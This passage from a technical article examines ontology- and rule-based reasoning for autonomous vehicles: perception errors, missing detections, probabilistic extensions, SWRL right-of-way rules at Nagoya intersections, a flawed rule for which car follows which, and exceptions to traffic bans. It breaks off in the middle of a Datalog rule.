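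*Deploying Spatial-Stream Query Answering in C-ITS Scenarios*, a later paper by Eiter, Ichise and colleagues, including Lihua Zhao of the Nagoya group, describes queries whose time windows can extend into the future. To find drivers about to run a red light, a query takes each vehicle's positions and speeds over the past 5 seconds and projects them 3 seconds ahead. It then looks for a vehicle moving faster than 30 kilometres an hour whose path crosses a lane while the light for that lane is red. The query treats predicted positions much like measured ones, although a driver may still brake.

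The choice of time window can change a query's answer. The speed-limit query in this system uses the highest speed in the past 5 seconds, so it can keep reporting a driver for speeding for several seconds after they slow down. That is reasonable for collecting statistics, but it would be irritating as a dashboard warning.

Eiter, Ichise and colleagues tested the queries on simulated traffic with about 20 to 150 vehicles. Average answer times ranged from 0.86 to 3.36 seconds, and the query for right-of-way rules was the slowest. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 12 to 47 metres in that time, so the facts may be out of date before the answer arrives. These delays are too long for deciding whether to brake, though they matter little for detecting a traffic jam.

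### RONNY at real intersections

Hummel's ontology, RONNY (short for "road network ontology"), shows how much a reasoner can add to incomplete sensor data. It contains rules about the geometry and construction of German roads. For example, where traffic keeps to the right, right-turn lanes are to the right of lanes that go straight on, and every lane for motor vehicles that meets a junction must lead somewhere.

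Hummel tested it on 23 real intersections. Nineteen were around Durlacher Tor, a busy traffic hub in Karlsruhe, one was in a suburb, and three were motorway entrances or exits. The reasoner had to determine what each lane was for, which pairs of lanes a driver could travel between, and which lane the car was in. The input came from a commercial navigation map, GPS and a stereo camera. However, Hummel added the number of lanes by hand, because the map didn't include it, and simulated the types of lane marking, because the program for recognising them wasn't ready.

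The reasoner finished for only 10 of the 23 intersections, and for only 4 when it also had to identify the car's own lane. An intersection of medium complexity took about an hour.

| Question | Correct answers | Left open | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a left-turn lane? | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Is this a lane for going straight on? | 37 | 5 | 0 |
| Is this a right-turn lane? | 39 | 3 | 0 |
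| Are motor vehicles allowed in this lane? | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| Are bicycles allowed in this lane? | 9 | 33 | 0 |
| Can a driver get from this lane to that one? | 21 | 32 | 0 |
| Which lane is the car in, before and after the junction? | 8 | 12 | 0 |

The first three rows are impressive because the sensors supplied no direct information about most of these lanes. The reasoner did badly on bicycles because few strict rules govern where bicycle lanes go in German cities. All 12 open cases in the last row come from the intersections where the reasoner couldn't finish the lane matching.

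The column of zeros is less informative, because a sound reasoner gives no wrong answers if its rules and data are correct, and Hummel explicitly left uncertainty in the sensor data out of the thesis. The zeros therefore support the rules about German roads, but they don't show how RONNY would perform if a camera detected a line incorrectly.

### How one false fact leads to a wrong decision

Consider again the car in Nagoya that is about to turn right while another car approaches in the oncoming direction. Suppose the oncoming road has two lanes, one for going straight on and one for turning right, and the second car is in the first of these. The turning car has to wait. But an error of 3 metres in the estimated position of the second car could produce this fact instead:

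```
car2   car:isRunningOn   OncomingRightTurnLane
```

The reasoner now concludes that the second car will also turn right. Two opposing right turns normally pass in front of each other without crossing, so it derives no conflict and no duty to give way. Every step follows from the rules and the stored facts, but the second car is actually going straight on, and the system lets the path planner turn in front of it. A separate collision check may still stop the turn, but perhaps only after the car has started to move.

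False facts can also lead to more false facts. Under a rule from Armand and colleagues, for example, a car following one that has to stop must stop too. If the software places a stop sign at the wrong intersection, it concludes that every car in the line has to stop, and each conclusion looks like a separate finding.

Some objects have no suitable class. Armand and colleagues point out that their ontology can reason only about the kinds of things it defines, and the moving things it defines are pedestrians and vehicles such as cars, trucks and bikes. Suppose the camera detects someone on an electric scooter. If the software drops the detection, the reasoner cannot take the rider into account. If the software classifies the rider as a pedestrian, the reasoner will treat the rider as someone who crosses only at crossings. The software could also use the general class of mobile entities, which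 would be correct, but rules written for vehicles or pedestrians would not apply. This last option is the safest if the general class has at least one rule of its own, such as keeping a certain distance. Developers could add a class for every new kind of vehicle, but Armand and colleagues warn that a larger ontology takes longer to reason over.

### When a detection is missing

A missed pedestrian is harder to deal with than a misplaced car, because there is no false fact to correct. Suppose the detector misses a woman standing beside a crossing. The software creates no individual for her, so the rule that slows cars for pedestrians near a crossing has nothing to apply to.

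The open-world assumption doesn't solve this. It stops the reasoner from inferring that the crossing is empty, but it doesn't make the reasoner infer that the car should slow down. A program that queries for pedestrians near the crossing still gets an empty result. If the program treats that result as "nobody is there", it makes the closed-world assumption outside the ontology, where it's harder to notice.

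"Unknown" can also mean either that the camera had a clear view of the kerb and found nobody, or that a parked van hid the kerb. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) lists as a drawback of ontologies that statements are either true or false, and that the only room for uncertainty is treating missing statements as unknown. One remedy is for the perception software to add a fact such as "this kerb is visible and clear" when it has checked an area. A rule can then permit the car to continue at full speed only if that fact exists. The software would not add the fact if a parked van hid the kerb, but it would still add it if the detector missed someone in plain view.

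Another remedy is to assume complete information only where there is reason to. Hummel added statements that the map's lists of roads, lanes and junctions were complete, but made no such assumption about the camera's list of lane markings. Similarly, the system that Eiter, Ichise and colleagues built for data streams counts only the known vehicles within each window, since it could never give a total under a strict open-world reading.

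Such assumptions fail when the list is incomplete. When Hummel checked correct, hand-made descriptions of the 23 intersections against the ontology, two of them produced contradictions. At both intersections, a bicycle lane led onto a separate cycle path that wasn't in the map. The ontology required every lane to lead to another lane, and the software had declared the map's list of lanes complete. Hummel fixed the problem by limiting the requirement to lanes for motor vehicles. This false assumption could be found because it caused a contradiction, but wrongly declaring that a detector has found all the pedestrians usually wouldn't cause one.

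Liu and colleagues treat the need for positive evidence as an advantage. Their system gives warnings about the scene to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Systems that search for relevant safety rules can retrieve ones that don't fit, such as a warning about hidden pedestrians on a street where nothing blocks the view. In Liu and colleagues' system, the scene must satisfy all of a SWRL rule's conditions before the rule adds the fact that one road user poses a risk to another. On 387 test scenes, the system scored 2.76 points higher on avoiding collisions and 1.30 points higher on overall planning than a version that retrieved rules by relevance. If perception misses a pedestrian, the rules can't produce a warning about that person, but the model also receives the camera images and may still react.

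### Putting numbers on doubt

The simplest way to handle an uncertain detection is to record a less specific fact. If the camera can't distinguish a dashed line from a solid one, Hummel's ontology can represent it as "dashed or solid", or simply as a line. The reasoner will then draw fewer conclusions, but safe ones. This doesn't work for a shape that may be either a pedestrian or a shadow, because it is uncertain whether any object is there at all.

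Most detectors give each detection a confidence score, and the software can create an individual only when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the car miss more pedestrians but brake for fewer shadows. Simple thresholds like this are one of the weaknesses that *KLDrive* (2026) addresses by pooling candidates from several detectors before building the facts. Once a detection passes the threshold, an ordinary rule treats a score of 0.6 the same as 0.99. Storing the score with the individual changes this only if the rules use it, and it isn't obvious how they should. A conclusion that needs three independent facts, each 90% certain, is about 73% certain, but facts from the same camera are rarely independent.

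A Markov logic network replaces strict rules with weighted ones. A situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a situation *x* is

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …)

where w₁ is the weight of the first rule, n₁(x) is the number of cases in which that rule holds in *x*, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all situations add up to 1.

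Here is how the method would work for the oncoming car in Nagoya, using invented weights. The first rule, with a weight of 2, is that a car in a right-turn lane turns right. If the software has assigned the car to that lane and applies only this rule, the odds of a right turn are e² to 1, a probability of 88%. A second rule, with a weight of 3, is that a car that isn't slowing down goes straight on. If the car isn't slowing down, either outcome breaks one of the rules, and the odds of a right turn become e² to e³, a probability of 27%. The software still holds the false fact about the lane, but that fact no longer determines the prediction by itself. Under strict logic, the two rules would have contradicted each other.

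*Ontology-based Reasoning Approach for Long-term Behavior Prediction of Road Users* (Fang, Yamaguchi and Khiat, 2019) applies this method to predicting what other road users will do. According to Zipfl and colleagues, the system uses the detected objects and their positions to describe the situation, including each road user's possible intentions, and the network then calculates how probable these intentions are. *Probabilistic Logic Reasoning About Traffic Scenes*, by Souza and Santos, uses a Markov logic network to interpret where a vehicle is on the road and how it is behaving, which is closer to the problem of finding the right lane. Hummel suggested extending RONNY in a similar way, keeping the strict rules and learning weights for patterns that are typical of intersections but not certain.

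This approach requires a lot of computation. *Heuristic Ranking in Tightly Coupled Probabilistic Description Logics* (2012), which combines Markov logic with a description logic, points out that exact calculation is intractable, so programs must approximate, for example by random sampling. The network needs a node for every possible fact about the known individuals. With 10 vehicles, the relation "is following" alone requires 100 nodes, and with 20 vehicles it requires 400. Somebody also has to choose the weights or learn them from data, and an engineer can't check a numerical weight, such as 2, against the Road Traffic Act. The network also doesn't assign any probability to a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected, because she is not among the known individuals.

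Fuzzy logic deals with a different kind of uncertainty. It allows a statement to be true to a degree, so "car 1 is following car 2" might be 0.5 true at 42 metres and 0.9 true at 25. This helps with the flicker problem, because a small change in distance produces only a small change in the degree. But the degree doesn't measure how likely the sensor is to be right. A car that is certainly there, at the edge of the following distance, is different from a car with a 50% chance of existing. In both fuzzy and probabilistic systems, the software must decide whether to brake, so it still needs a threshold at the end of the calculation.

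### Checking facts against one another

Some false facts can be detected because they contradict others. Eiter and colleagues give the example of an ontology in which nothing can be both a car and a bicycle. If one sensor reports a car, another reports a bicycle, and the software has established that they mean the same object, the reasoner will find the contradiction but can't determine which sensor is wrong. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so OWL reasoners generally report the problem and stop drawing conclusions. One mislabelled bicycle could leave the autonomous vehicle without any right-of-way decision until another program removes one of the conflicting facts.

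Restricting which types of object a relation can link prevents some errors. *GraphPilot* (2025) builds a graph of road users, traffic lights, signs and lanes at each moment, and allows each type of link only between certain types of node. For instance, a traffic light can control a lane, but a pedestrian can't. The restriction is mainly meant to keep the graph small, but it also excludes absurd facts. It doesn't exclude plausible errors, such as linking a traffic light to the neighbouring lane.

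Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, use the behaviour of other drivers as evidence. If several cars leave a lane at the same place, far from any intersection, their program infers that something is blocking it, even if the detector has found nothing there. If a group of cars is driving across the intersection in front of the ego vehicle, the program infers that the ego vehicle's light is red. The blocked-lane inference also avoids the problem of missing classes, since the program doesn't need to identify the obstacle.

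In the CARLA driving simulator, this method correctly identified traffic lights and obstacles that the perception model had got wrong. Instead of OWL, it uses logic programming, which allows default rules with exceptions, such as "drivers usually stop at a red light". The check can run all the time or only when the perception model outputs high uncertainty. The second option saves computing time but misses errors the model makes when its uncertainty is low.

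The method also depends on other drivers being present and behaving sensibly. On an empty road, it has no drivers to learn from. Two cars are enough to form a group, so two drivers who change lanes for their own reasons could lead the program to infer an obstacle that doesn't exist. The program looks for groups within a 20-second window, and a traffic light can easily change in that time.

### Slowing down when in doubt

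When neither probabilities nor checks settle a question, the car can fall back on a cautious action. Suppose it approaches a crossing where a parked van hides the kerb. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. At 30 kilometres an hour, it needs about 15 metres. Slowing down before the crossing therefore protects a pedestrian whom the sensors cannot yet detect.

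This caution adds time to a trip, however. Driving 100 metres at 30 instead of 50 kilometres an hour takes almost 5 seconds longer, and a city street may have a parked van near every crossing. Armand and colleagues accept some delay even for people who are in plain view. Their system requires a car to be ready to slow down for anyone standing beside a crossing, and in their trial the pedestrian never crossed. Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection because it has lost track of its lane may block traffic that has a green light. The cautious action therefore depends on where the car is, and the car may be wrong about that too.

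## From facts to a decision at an intersection without lights

Once the software has loaded the map and matched the nearby cars to lanes, the reasoner can work out which cars have to wait. Zhao and colleagues built their decision-making system for uncontrolled intersections, which have no traffic lights, and for narrow two-way roads. Both are common in Japanese cities, and drivers there can rely only on the traffic rules and each other. A later feasibility study, *Ontology-Based Driving Decision Making* (Zhao, Ichise and colleagues, 2017), focused on the intersections.

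The system makes each decision in seven steps:

1. The sensors send new data to the system.
2. Queries look up the lane the car is on, the next lane on its route and the direction it will take to get there.
3. If there is a warning of a possible collision, the software adds it to the knowledge base, along with the other car's velocity, position and heading.
4. The reasoner applies the right-of-way rules to all the facts.
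5. Another query retrieves the resulting command and the cars that the ego vehicle has to give way to.
6. The system sends the command, which is "Stop", "Go", "ToLeft" or "Give Way", to the path planner.
7. The software deletes the temporary facts, so the next cycle starts with only the map, the route and the rules.

Because of the third step, the reasoner doesn't have to work out priority on an empty road or for a car parked in a side street. But the right-of-way rules then depend on the collision warning. If the warning component doesn't detect that two paths cross, the reasoner never applies the rules to that pair of cars.

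### The right turn in full

Take the stretch of MotoYagotoRoad from the map example, with the prefix "YagotoIshizaka" left off the names. Car 1, the ego vehicle, is on lane 1 of segment 4 and approaching the intersection. This time its route turns right into a side road, and car 2 is coming the other way on segment 5. The side road, the lane directions and the two cars are fictional. The map and the route supply these facts:

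```
Int4_5    is a                     UncontrolledIntersection
RS4Lane1  control:nextPathSegment  Int4_5
Int4_5    control:nextPathSegment  SideRoadLane1
RS4Lane1  map:turnRightTo          SideRoadLane1
RS5Lane2  map:goStraightTo         RS4Lane2
```

The map has to include the fact that an intersection has no traffic lights, which is easy to forget. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner can't infer this just because the map doesn't list any lights.

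In step 2, the queries follow the route from lane 1 through the intersection to the side road, and find that the map links the two lanes with `map:turnRightTo`. Car 1 is therefore going to turn right. In step 3, the software adds the warning and the facts about car 2. If car 1 is heading 5 degrees east of north and car 2 is heading 185 degrees, they are facing each other. The temporary facts are now:

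```
car1  car:isRunningOn   RS4Lane1
car1  turnsRightAt      Int4_5
car2  car:isRunningOn   RS5Lane2
car2  isOncomingTo      car1
car1  collisionWarning  car2
```

Zhao and colleagues wrote their right-of-way rules in SWRL. The rule below is reconstructed from their published description, and only the prefixed names come from their ontologies.

```
turnsRightAt(?a,?x) ∧ UncontrolledIntersection(?x)
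∧ isOncomingTo(?b,?a) ∧ car:isRunningOn(?b,?lane)
∧ map:goStraightTo(?lane,?exit) ∧ collisionWarning(?a,?b)
→ control:giveWay(?a,?b)
```

In words, if car *a* is turning right at an intersection without lights, car *b* is coming towards it in a lane that leads straight on, and there is a collision warning for the two, then *a* has to give way to *b*. The reasoner looks for individuals that fit all six conditions. It finds them with car 1 as *a*, car 2 as *b*, Int4_5 as the intersection, RS5Lane2 as the lane and RS4Lane2 as the exit, and adds one fact:

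```
car1  control:giveWay  car2
```

The query in step 5 returns "Give Way" and car 2, and the path planner holds car 1 back. Once car 2 has passed, there is no collision warning in the next cycle and the rule no longer applies.

Article 37 also protects oncoming cars that turn left, so the system needs a second rule with `map:turnLeftTo` in place of `map:goStraightTo`. Both rules together would still cover only part of the law, since the Road Traffic Act's section on intersections runs from Article 34 to Article 37-2 in the version from Japanese Law Translation.

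The reconstructed rule depends on where car 2 *can* go, because its position, velocity and heading don't reveal where it *will* go until it starts to turn. A stricter rule might apply only if the software has established that car 2 is going straight on. In a lane shared by cars going straight and cars turning, the software often couldn't establish this, so the rule wouldn't require car 1 to wait. With the looser rule, car 1 sometimes loses a few seconds waiting for a car that then turns right as well.

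"Go" is harder to derive than "Give Way" because SWRL cannot express the rule that a car may go if it doesn't have to give way to anyone. O'Connor's *The Semantic Web Rule Language* explains that the language has no way to put "not" in front of a condition like this. An engineer can have the program that runs the query treat an empty answer as "Go", which is a closed-world assumption outside the ontology, or write separate rules that derive "Go" for each pair of cars in which the ego vehicle has priority. With separate rules, the software must choose "Give Way" when the reasoner derives both results. For example, a third car coming out of the side road, on car 1's right, normally has to let car 1 go first, so the reasoner would derive "Go" because of the third car and "Give Way" because of car 2.

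### Deleting the temporary facts

Without the seventh step, car 1 might wait forever, because SWRL rules can add facts but can't change or remove them. O'Connor illustrates this with a rule intended to raise a person's age by one. The rule would never stop running, because it would add a new age without removing the old one, then apply again to the new age.

The same thing happens with cars. Two seconds after the decision, car 2 has travelled 22 metres at 40 kilometres an hour and is leaving the intersection on RS4Lane2. The software adds this as a new fact. If the old fact about RS5Lane2 and the collision warning are still in the knowledge base, all six conditions still hold, and the reasoner again concludes that car 1 must give way to car 2, even though it has already gone.

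Stating in the ontology that a vehicle is on only one lane at a time would not remove the old position. OWL allows one thing to have two names, so the reasoner would infer that RS5Lane2 and RS4Lane2 are the same lane. If the map also states that they are different lanes, the reasoner will report a contradiction.

An ordinary program outside the logic therefore has to delete the facts. If the software has saved the conclusion, the program must delete that too, because removing car 2's position doesn't remove a stored `control:giveWay`. The stream queries described earlier have a similar effect because their moving window drops old readings automatically.

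Deleting everything also means that in the next cycle the system has no record that car 2 slowed down a moment ago or has been standing at the intersection for ten seconds. If a traffic rule depends on who arrived first, the software has to store the arrival times elsewhere and add them again in each cycle.

### Two cars on a narrow road

The second situation is a street so narrow that cars in both directions share one lane. When two cars meet there, neither is turning, so the rule for right turns doesn't apply. The useful command here is "ToLeft", because if each car keeps to its own left, they can pass each other on the right. This rule is again a reconstruction:

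```
TwoWayLane(?lane) ∧ car:isRunningOn(?a,?lane)
∧ car:isRunningOn(?b,?lane) ∧ hasOppositeHeading(?a,?b)
∧ collisionWarning(?a,?b)
→ moveLeftFor(?a,?b)
```

The condition about headings has to distinguish an oncoming car from one driving ahead in the same direction. It could require the two headings to differ by between 150 and 210 degrees. Headings of 10 and 190 degrees differ by 180, so the rule applies. Headings of 10 and 350 degrees differ by 340, so the rule doesn't apply, which is correct because the two cars are driving in nearly the same direction.

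Unlike the rule for right turns, this one gives both cars the same instruction, which works only if they have room to move left at once. Two cars that are each 1.8 metres wide leave only 40 centimetres in a 4-metre lane for the gap between them and the gaps on either side, so one has to stop where the road is wider and let the other through. If both stopped, neither would get through, so this case needs a rule for choosing which one stops. Such a rule would need the width of the road, the widths of both cars and the position of the nearest wide spot. Otherwise, the path planner has to handle the problem.

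### Three cars, a pedestrian and a stop line

In both Nagoya examples, the reasoner considers two cars at a time. Armand and colleagues wanted to know how one car's duty affects the cars behind it. Their hand-typed scene has three cars driving towards a stop intersection, with a pedestrian crossing on the way. An earlier example used only two of these cars.

| Road user or object | Distance from the ego vehicle |
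|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 0 m |
| Middle car | 30 m |
| Pedestrian, beside the road | 55 m |
| Pedestrian crossing | 56 m |
| Lead car | 65 m |
| Stop line | 85 m |

Some of the 14 rules turn these distances into relations, such as "is following" and "is about to reach". Others turn the relations into duties under French traffic law. A pedestrian within 3 metres of a crossing counts as close to it. The thresholds for following a car (42 metres) and being about to reach something (70 metres) are the same as before.

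The reasoner first infers that the pedestrian is close to the crossing and may therefore step out. The lead car is already past the crossing and 20 metres from the stop line, so it has to stop at the line but does not have to respond to the pedestrian. The middle car is 25 metres from the pedestrian, 55 metres from the line and 35 metres behind the lead car. It has to slow down for the crossing, stop behind the lead car, and later stop at the line. The ego vehicle is 55 metres from the pedestrian and 30 metres behind the middle car, so it has to slow down for the crossing and stop behind the middle car. The ego vehicle is too far from the stop line to have to stop there yet, but the reasoner infers that it will reach the line and stop. The ontology uses separate properties for what a vehicle has to do now and what it will do later.

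In this scene, the middle car would have to stop even without the lead car, because it is within 70 metres of the line. The chain reaction is easier to see if the line is 130 metres from the ego vehicle instead of 85. Then only the lead car, 65 metres from the line, is close enough for the stop rule to apply. One short rule, applied twice, requires the middle car to stop because it is following the lead car, and the ego vehicle to stop because it is following the middle car.

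The chain can continue for as long as each car is within 42 metres of the next. In a line of ten cars 40 metres apart, the last car is 360 metres behind the first. At 50 kilometres an hour, it needs 26 seconds to cover that distance, and by then the first car will probably have stopped and driven on. The reasoner still concludes that the last car has to stop, because the duties have no times attached.

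Armand and colleagues meant their system to help a human driver, not to send these conclusions to a path planner, so they added classes for things the driver should be aware of. When the driver's own car must stop at an intersection, for example, the reasoner assigns it to the class "Stop intersection ahead". When the car in front must stop for a pedestrian, the reasoner assigns the driver's car to "Pedestrian before 1 leader". Another program can then check whether the driver has noticed. Armand and colleagues argue that a conventional assistance system would monitor only the car in front and would take the pedestrian into account only after that car had driven past, so the chain of rules gives the driver more warning.

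### Testing the rule for following

Everything in this example depends on who is following whom, and the printed rule for that relation is wrong. Its first conditions pick out two vehicles, `?v1` and `?v2`, and look up how far each is from the ego vehicle (`?d1` and `?d2`) and the threshold for following (`?fParam`). The rule then ends like this:

```
subtract(?sub,?d2,?d1) ∧ lessThan(?diff,?fParam)
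→ isFollowing(?v2,?v1)
```

The rule is supposed to subtract one car's distance from the other's and compare the result with the threshold, but it stores the result as `?sub` and compares `?diff`, a variable that appears nowhere else. *SWRL* (Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues, 2004) defines the language so that a rule applies to every combination of values that meets its conditions. Some number below 42 can always serve as `?diff`, so the comparison is always true and every car follows every car, including itself. With three cars, the rule produces nine facts, two of which are correct. Software can't list every number below 42, so in practice a reasoner may instead reject the rule or derive nothing from it.

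Replacing `?diff` with `?sub` seems to be the obvious correction. The condition is then that the follower's distance minus the leader's distance is less than 42 metres. The table applies it to all nine pairs:

| Pair | Difference | Does the rule apply? | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle follows middle car | −30 m | Yes | Yes |
| Middle car follows lead car | −35 m | Yes | Yes |
| Ego vehicle follows lead car | −65 m | Yes | No, it is too far away |
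| Middle car follows ego vehicle | 30 m | Yes | No, it is in front |
| Lead car follows middle car | 35 m | Yes | No, it is in front |
| Lead car follows ego vehicle | 65 m | No | Yes |
| Each car follows itself (three pairs) | 0 m | Yes | No |

The rule still produces eight facts, but only two of them are right, because it has no lower limit and any negative number is less than 42.

Adding a lower limit of zero makes matters worse. Only the differences of 30 and 35 metres remain, so the reasoner infers that the middle car is following the ego vehicle and the lead car is following the middle car, both of which are backwards. The ego vehicle is no longer following anyone, so its duty to stop behind the middle car disappears. An engineer also has to reverse the subtraction, making it the leader's distance minus the follower's. The rule then produces only the two correct facts. No car follows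 itself, because the difference must be greater than zero.

Armand and colleagues report correct conclusions for this scene, so their software must have used a different version of the rule, and they probably introduced the errors when writing the paper. Still, anyone who copied the rule from the paper would get a faulty system. Even the corrected rule is incomplete. It needs a condition that the two cars are in the same lane, and a convention for recording distances to cars behind the ego vehicle. If the software records a car 20 metres behind as 20 rather than −20, the reasoner will infer that the ego vehicle is following it.

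### How to find such errors

SWRL does little to catch mistakes like these. Horrocks and colleagues require every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in its conditions too, but `?diff` appears only in a condition, so the rule passes. Under their definition, an addition written with two terms instead of three isn't an error. The condition is never true, so the rule looks normal but never produces anything. The order of the terms can also cause mistakes. The result of a calculation usually comes first, so `subtract(?sub,?d2,?d1)` means that `?sub` is `?d2` minus `?d1`.

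An engineer could also add the condition `differentFrom(?v1,?v2)` to keep the rule from concluding that a car follows itself. But, as O'Connor points out, individuals count as different only if somebody has said so. If the perception software creates car 1 and car 2 without stating that they are different, the condition is never met and the rule finds no followers at all. This error is harder to notice than a car following itself, because nothing appears in the output.

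The most useful check is probably to work out by hand which facts should follow from a small scene and compare them with the reasoner's output, as the table does. The list of expected facts has to be complete, because six of the eight facts that the partly corrected rule produces shouldn't be there. An engineer who checked only that the ego vehicle was following the middle car would have passed the rule.

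Some of the checking can be done with the ontology. OWL allows an engineer to declare that nothing can follow itself and that two things can't follow each other. The reasoner will then report a contradiction for the rule that produced eight facts. It won't report one for the version with the lower limit, because that version's two backwards facts are consistent with each other, so this check can't replace the worked scene. O'Connor also warns that rules can contradict the ontology they belong to, and that with some tools the user has to run a reasoner repeatedly to find out.

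For right-of-way rules, engineers can test every combination. Two cars that approach an intersection from opposite directions can each turn left, go straight on or turn right, which makes nine cases. Assume that each road has one lane in each direction, that both cars use the reconstructed rules for right turns, and that both get a collision warning whatever they do:

| | Car 2 turns left | Car 2 goes straight | Car 2 turns right |
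|---|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 turns left** | Nobody waits | Nobody waits | Car 2 waits |
| **Car 1 goes straight** | Nobody waits | Nobody waits | Car 2 waits |
| **Car 1 turns right** | Car 1 waits | Car 1 waits | Both wait |

Whenever the paths cross or merge, exactly one car should wait, and the first eight cases are correct. In the ninth, each car waits for the other because the rule is based on where the oncoming car can go. Two opposing right turns don't normally cross, so the warning would usually be a false alarm, but it would still stop both cars. The rule needs some way to let them go, such as a fact that the other car is signalling right. Checking pairs of cars also misses problems with larger groups. If four cars arrive at once from four directions and each has to give way to the one on its left, none of them can move, even though a check of each pair would find no problem.

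The number of cases grows quickly with more cars, pedestrians, signs and types of intersection. Hovi and Ichise (2021), in *Explanatory Rule Generation for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems*, argue that traffic is so complex that rules for it are difficult to write by hand. They instead generate rules from data, using an ontology as the vocabulary so that people can still read the result. Their rules were correct for the scope of the experiment, but data that contain no right turns across oncoming traffic can't produce a rule about them. Generated rules need the same tests as handwritten ones.

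### What the command leaves open

Even a correct command leaves most of the driving undecided. The command is "Stop" whether the car has 30 metres or 12 metres left. From 50 kilometres an hour, stopping in 30 metres requires braking at about 3.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. Stopping in 12 metres requires about 8, close to the limit on a dry road. The path planner and the controller have to work out how hard to brake and exactly what path to take. Kanagawa Prefectural Police tell drivers to move towards the centre line before a right turn, and then to turn slowly just behind the centre of the intersection. "Give Way" includes none of these details, though a car that waits in the wrong place can block the traffic behind it.

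The rules don't specify how large a gap in the oncoming traffic has to be, either. If a right turn takes 5 seconds, an oncoming car at 40 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in that time. A car 50 metres away is therefore too close, while one 200 metres away isn't in the way, but the rules treat both as oncoming cars in a lane that leads straight on. The Nagoya design distinguishes them with a collision warning, whose time horizon is set outside the ontology. At the same speed, a 5-second horizon makes car 1 wait for cars within 56 metres, and an 8-second horizon makes it wait for cars within 89 metres.

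Drivers also don't always follow traffic rules. Armand and colleagues explicitly assume that vehicles obey the rules and pedestrians cross at crossings. This assumption is fairly harmless in their scene, because if the middle car ignores the stop line, the ego vehicle has only prepared to stop slightly earlier than it needed to for its own stop at the line. The assumption is more dangerous when the ego vehicle has priority. If it is going straight on and an oncoming driver wants to turn right, the reasoner correctly derives that the other driver has to give way. "Go" is then the legally correct command, even if that driver begins to turn in front of the ego vehicle. Preventing a crash requires a component that tracks what the other car is actually doing.

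Drivers also give up their priority. Suppose car 2 stops before the intersection and its driver flashes the headlights to let car 1 turn. The published ontologies describe lanes, routes and vehicles, and the rules above don't cover a flash of the headlights. If the collision warning continues, the command remains "Give Way" and both cars wait. If the warning ends because car 2 has stopped, the command may change to "Go", but it would also change if car 2 had stopped for a pedestrian and was about to drive on.

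## Traffic rules with exceptions, conflicts and national differences

A lorry has broken down in an autonomous car's lane on a two-way street. The lane has a pavement on one side and a solid line on the other, and the traffic rules forbid crossing the line. A sensible driver waits for a while, checks that the oncoming lane is empty, and crosses anyway. A car that follows the rule strictly could be stuck behind the lorry for hours.

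The driver treats the ban as a general rule that can fail in unusual circumstances. Reasoning with such rules is called defeasible, the term that *Know Your Exceptions* uses for it. OWL and SWRL don't support it because they are monotonic, so a new fact never withdraws an earlier conclusion. Suppose an engineer writes this rule:

`isOn(?a,?l1) ∧ solidLineBetween(?l1,?l2) → mustNotEnter(?a,?l2)`

The reasoner still derives the ban after the perception software has reported the lorry. If the engineer adds a second rule that concludes `mayEnter` when something blocks the lane, the path planner gets both answers. If the ontology declares the two answers incompatible, the reasoner reports a contradiction instead. Deleting temporary facts after each cycle, as the Nagoya system does, doesn't prevent this, because both conclusions come from the same cycle. The engineer also can't limit the ban to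 unblocked lanes, because SWRL has no "not" for such a condition.

### Leaving the ban in place

Morignot and Nashashibi, at the French research institute INRIA, started from a similar scene in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, with a lorry that has stopped to unload. They kept the ban and wrote a rule about what the car does next. Here it is in a slightly shortened form:

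```
isOn(?a,?l1) ∧ isOn(?b,?l1) ∧ isAfter(?a,?b)
∧ hasMotion(?a,Stopped) ∧ hasEmotion(?a,Nervous)
∧ isIllegal(?l1,?l2) ∧ isClear(?l2)
→ isNextOn(?a,?l2)
```

Car *a* has stopped behind vehicle *b* in lane 1. Moving to lane 2 is illegal, but lane 2 is clear and the driver of *a* is "nervous", so the reasoner concludes that *a* will be in lane 2 next. These facts don't contradict each other, because one describes the law and the other describes the car's next move.

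The "emotion" represents how long the car has waited. Another program has to change it from "relaxed" to "nervous" after a long enough wait, and Morignot and Nashashibi leave the length of that wait to cognitive psychology. A program also has to keep the list of clear lanes up to date.

Morignot and Nashashibi tried the rules on two scenes they had described by hand. In the first, the car crossed the line if the driver was nervous and stayed behind the lorry if the driver was relaxed. In the second, it drove onto the pavement. The rules worked as intended in both scenes, but as printed they have no condition about why vehicle *b* has stopped, so a car in a long queue at a red light could pull out and overtake. The pavement rule also doesn't require the pavement to be clear, so the car could drive at pedestrians. The ontology came from the driving experience of laboratory staff, not from legal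 texts.

*An ontology-based model for handling rule exceptions in traffic scenes* (2022), by Ya Wang of the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems and colleagues, also deals with exceptions that current traffic regulations don't state. Its model resolves them by combining perception data with formalised traffic rules. Wang and colleagues argue that a system can't easily learn such exceptions from statistics alone, which is plausible because exceptions are rare. But an ontology has a similar weakness, because somebody has to think of an exception before writing a rule for it.

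A year later, Grabowski and Wang added knowledge from official standards in *A Concept to Support AI Models by Using Ontologies*. They formalised Germany's technical specification for lane markings, which can help a car identify the type of line it is about to cross. For example, a broken line with 1-metre dashes and 2-metre gaps borders a cycle lane, while 3-metre dashes and 6-metre gaps mark an ordinary urban lane. The two patterns have the same proportions, so a camera can confuse them. If the camera recognises a cycle lane on the far side of the line, a SWRL rule can classify the line as a cycle-lane border.

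The queries returned the expected answers, although the reasoning about cycle lanes took more than 10 seconds. The specification dates from 1980 and was revised in 1993. Some German streets are older, so a conclusion correctly deduced from the specification can still be wrong about a particular street.

### Treating a missing fact as false

Datalog, another rule language, can express the condition that SWRL can't. With an extension called negation as failure, a rule can apply because a fact is absent, as Oxford Semantic Technologies' *Reasoning* explains in its documentation for the reasoner RDFox. The ban then becomes:

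```
mustNotEnter(a,l2) ← isOn(a,l1), solidLineBetween(l1,l2),
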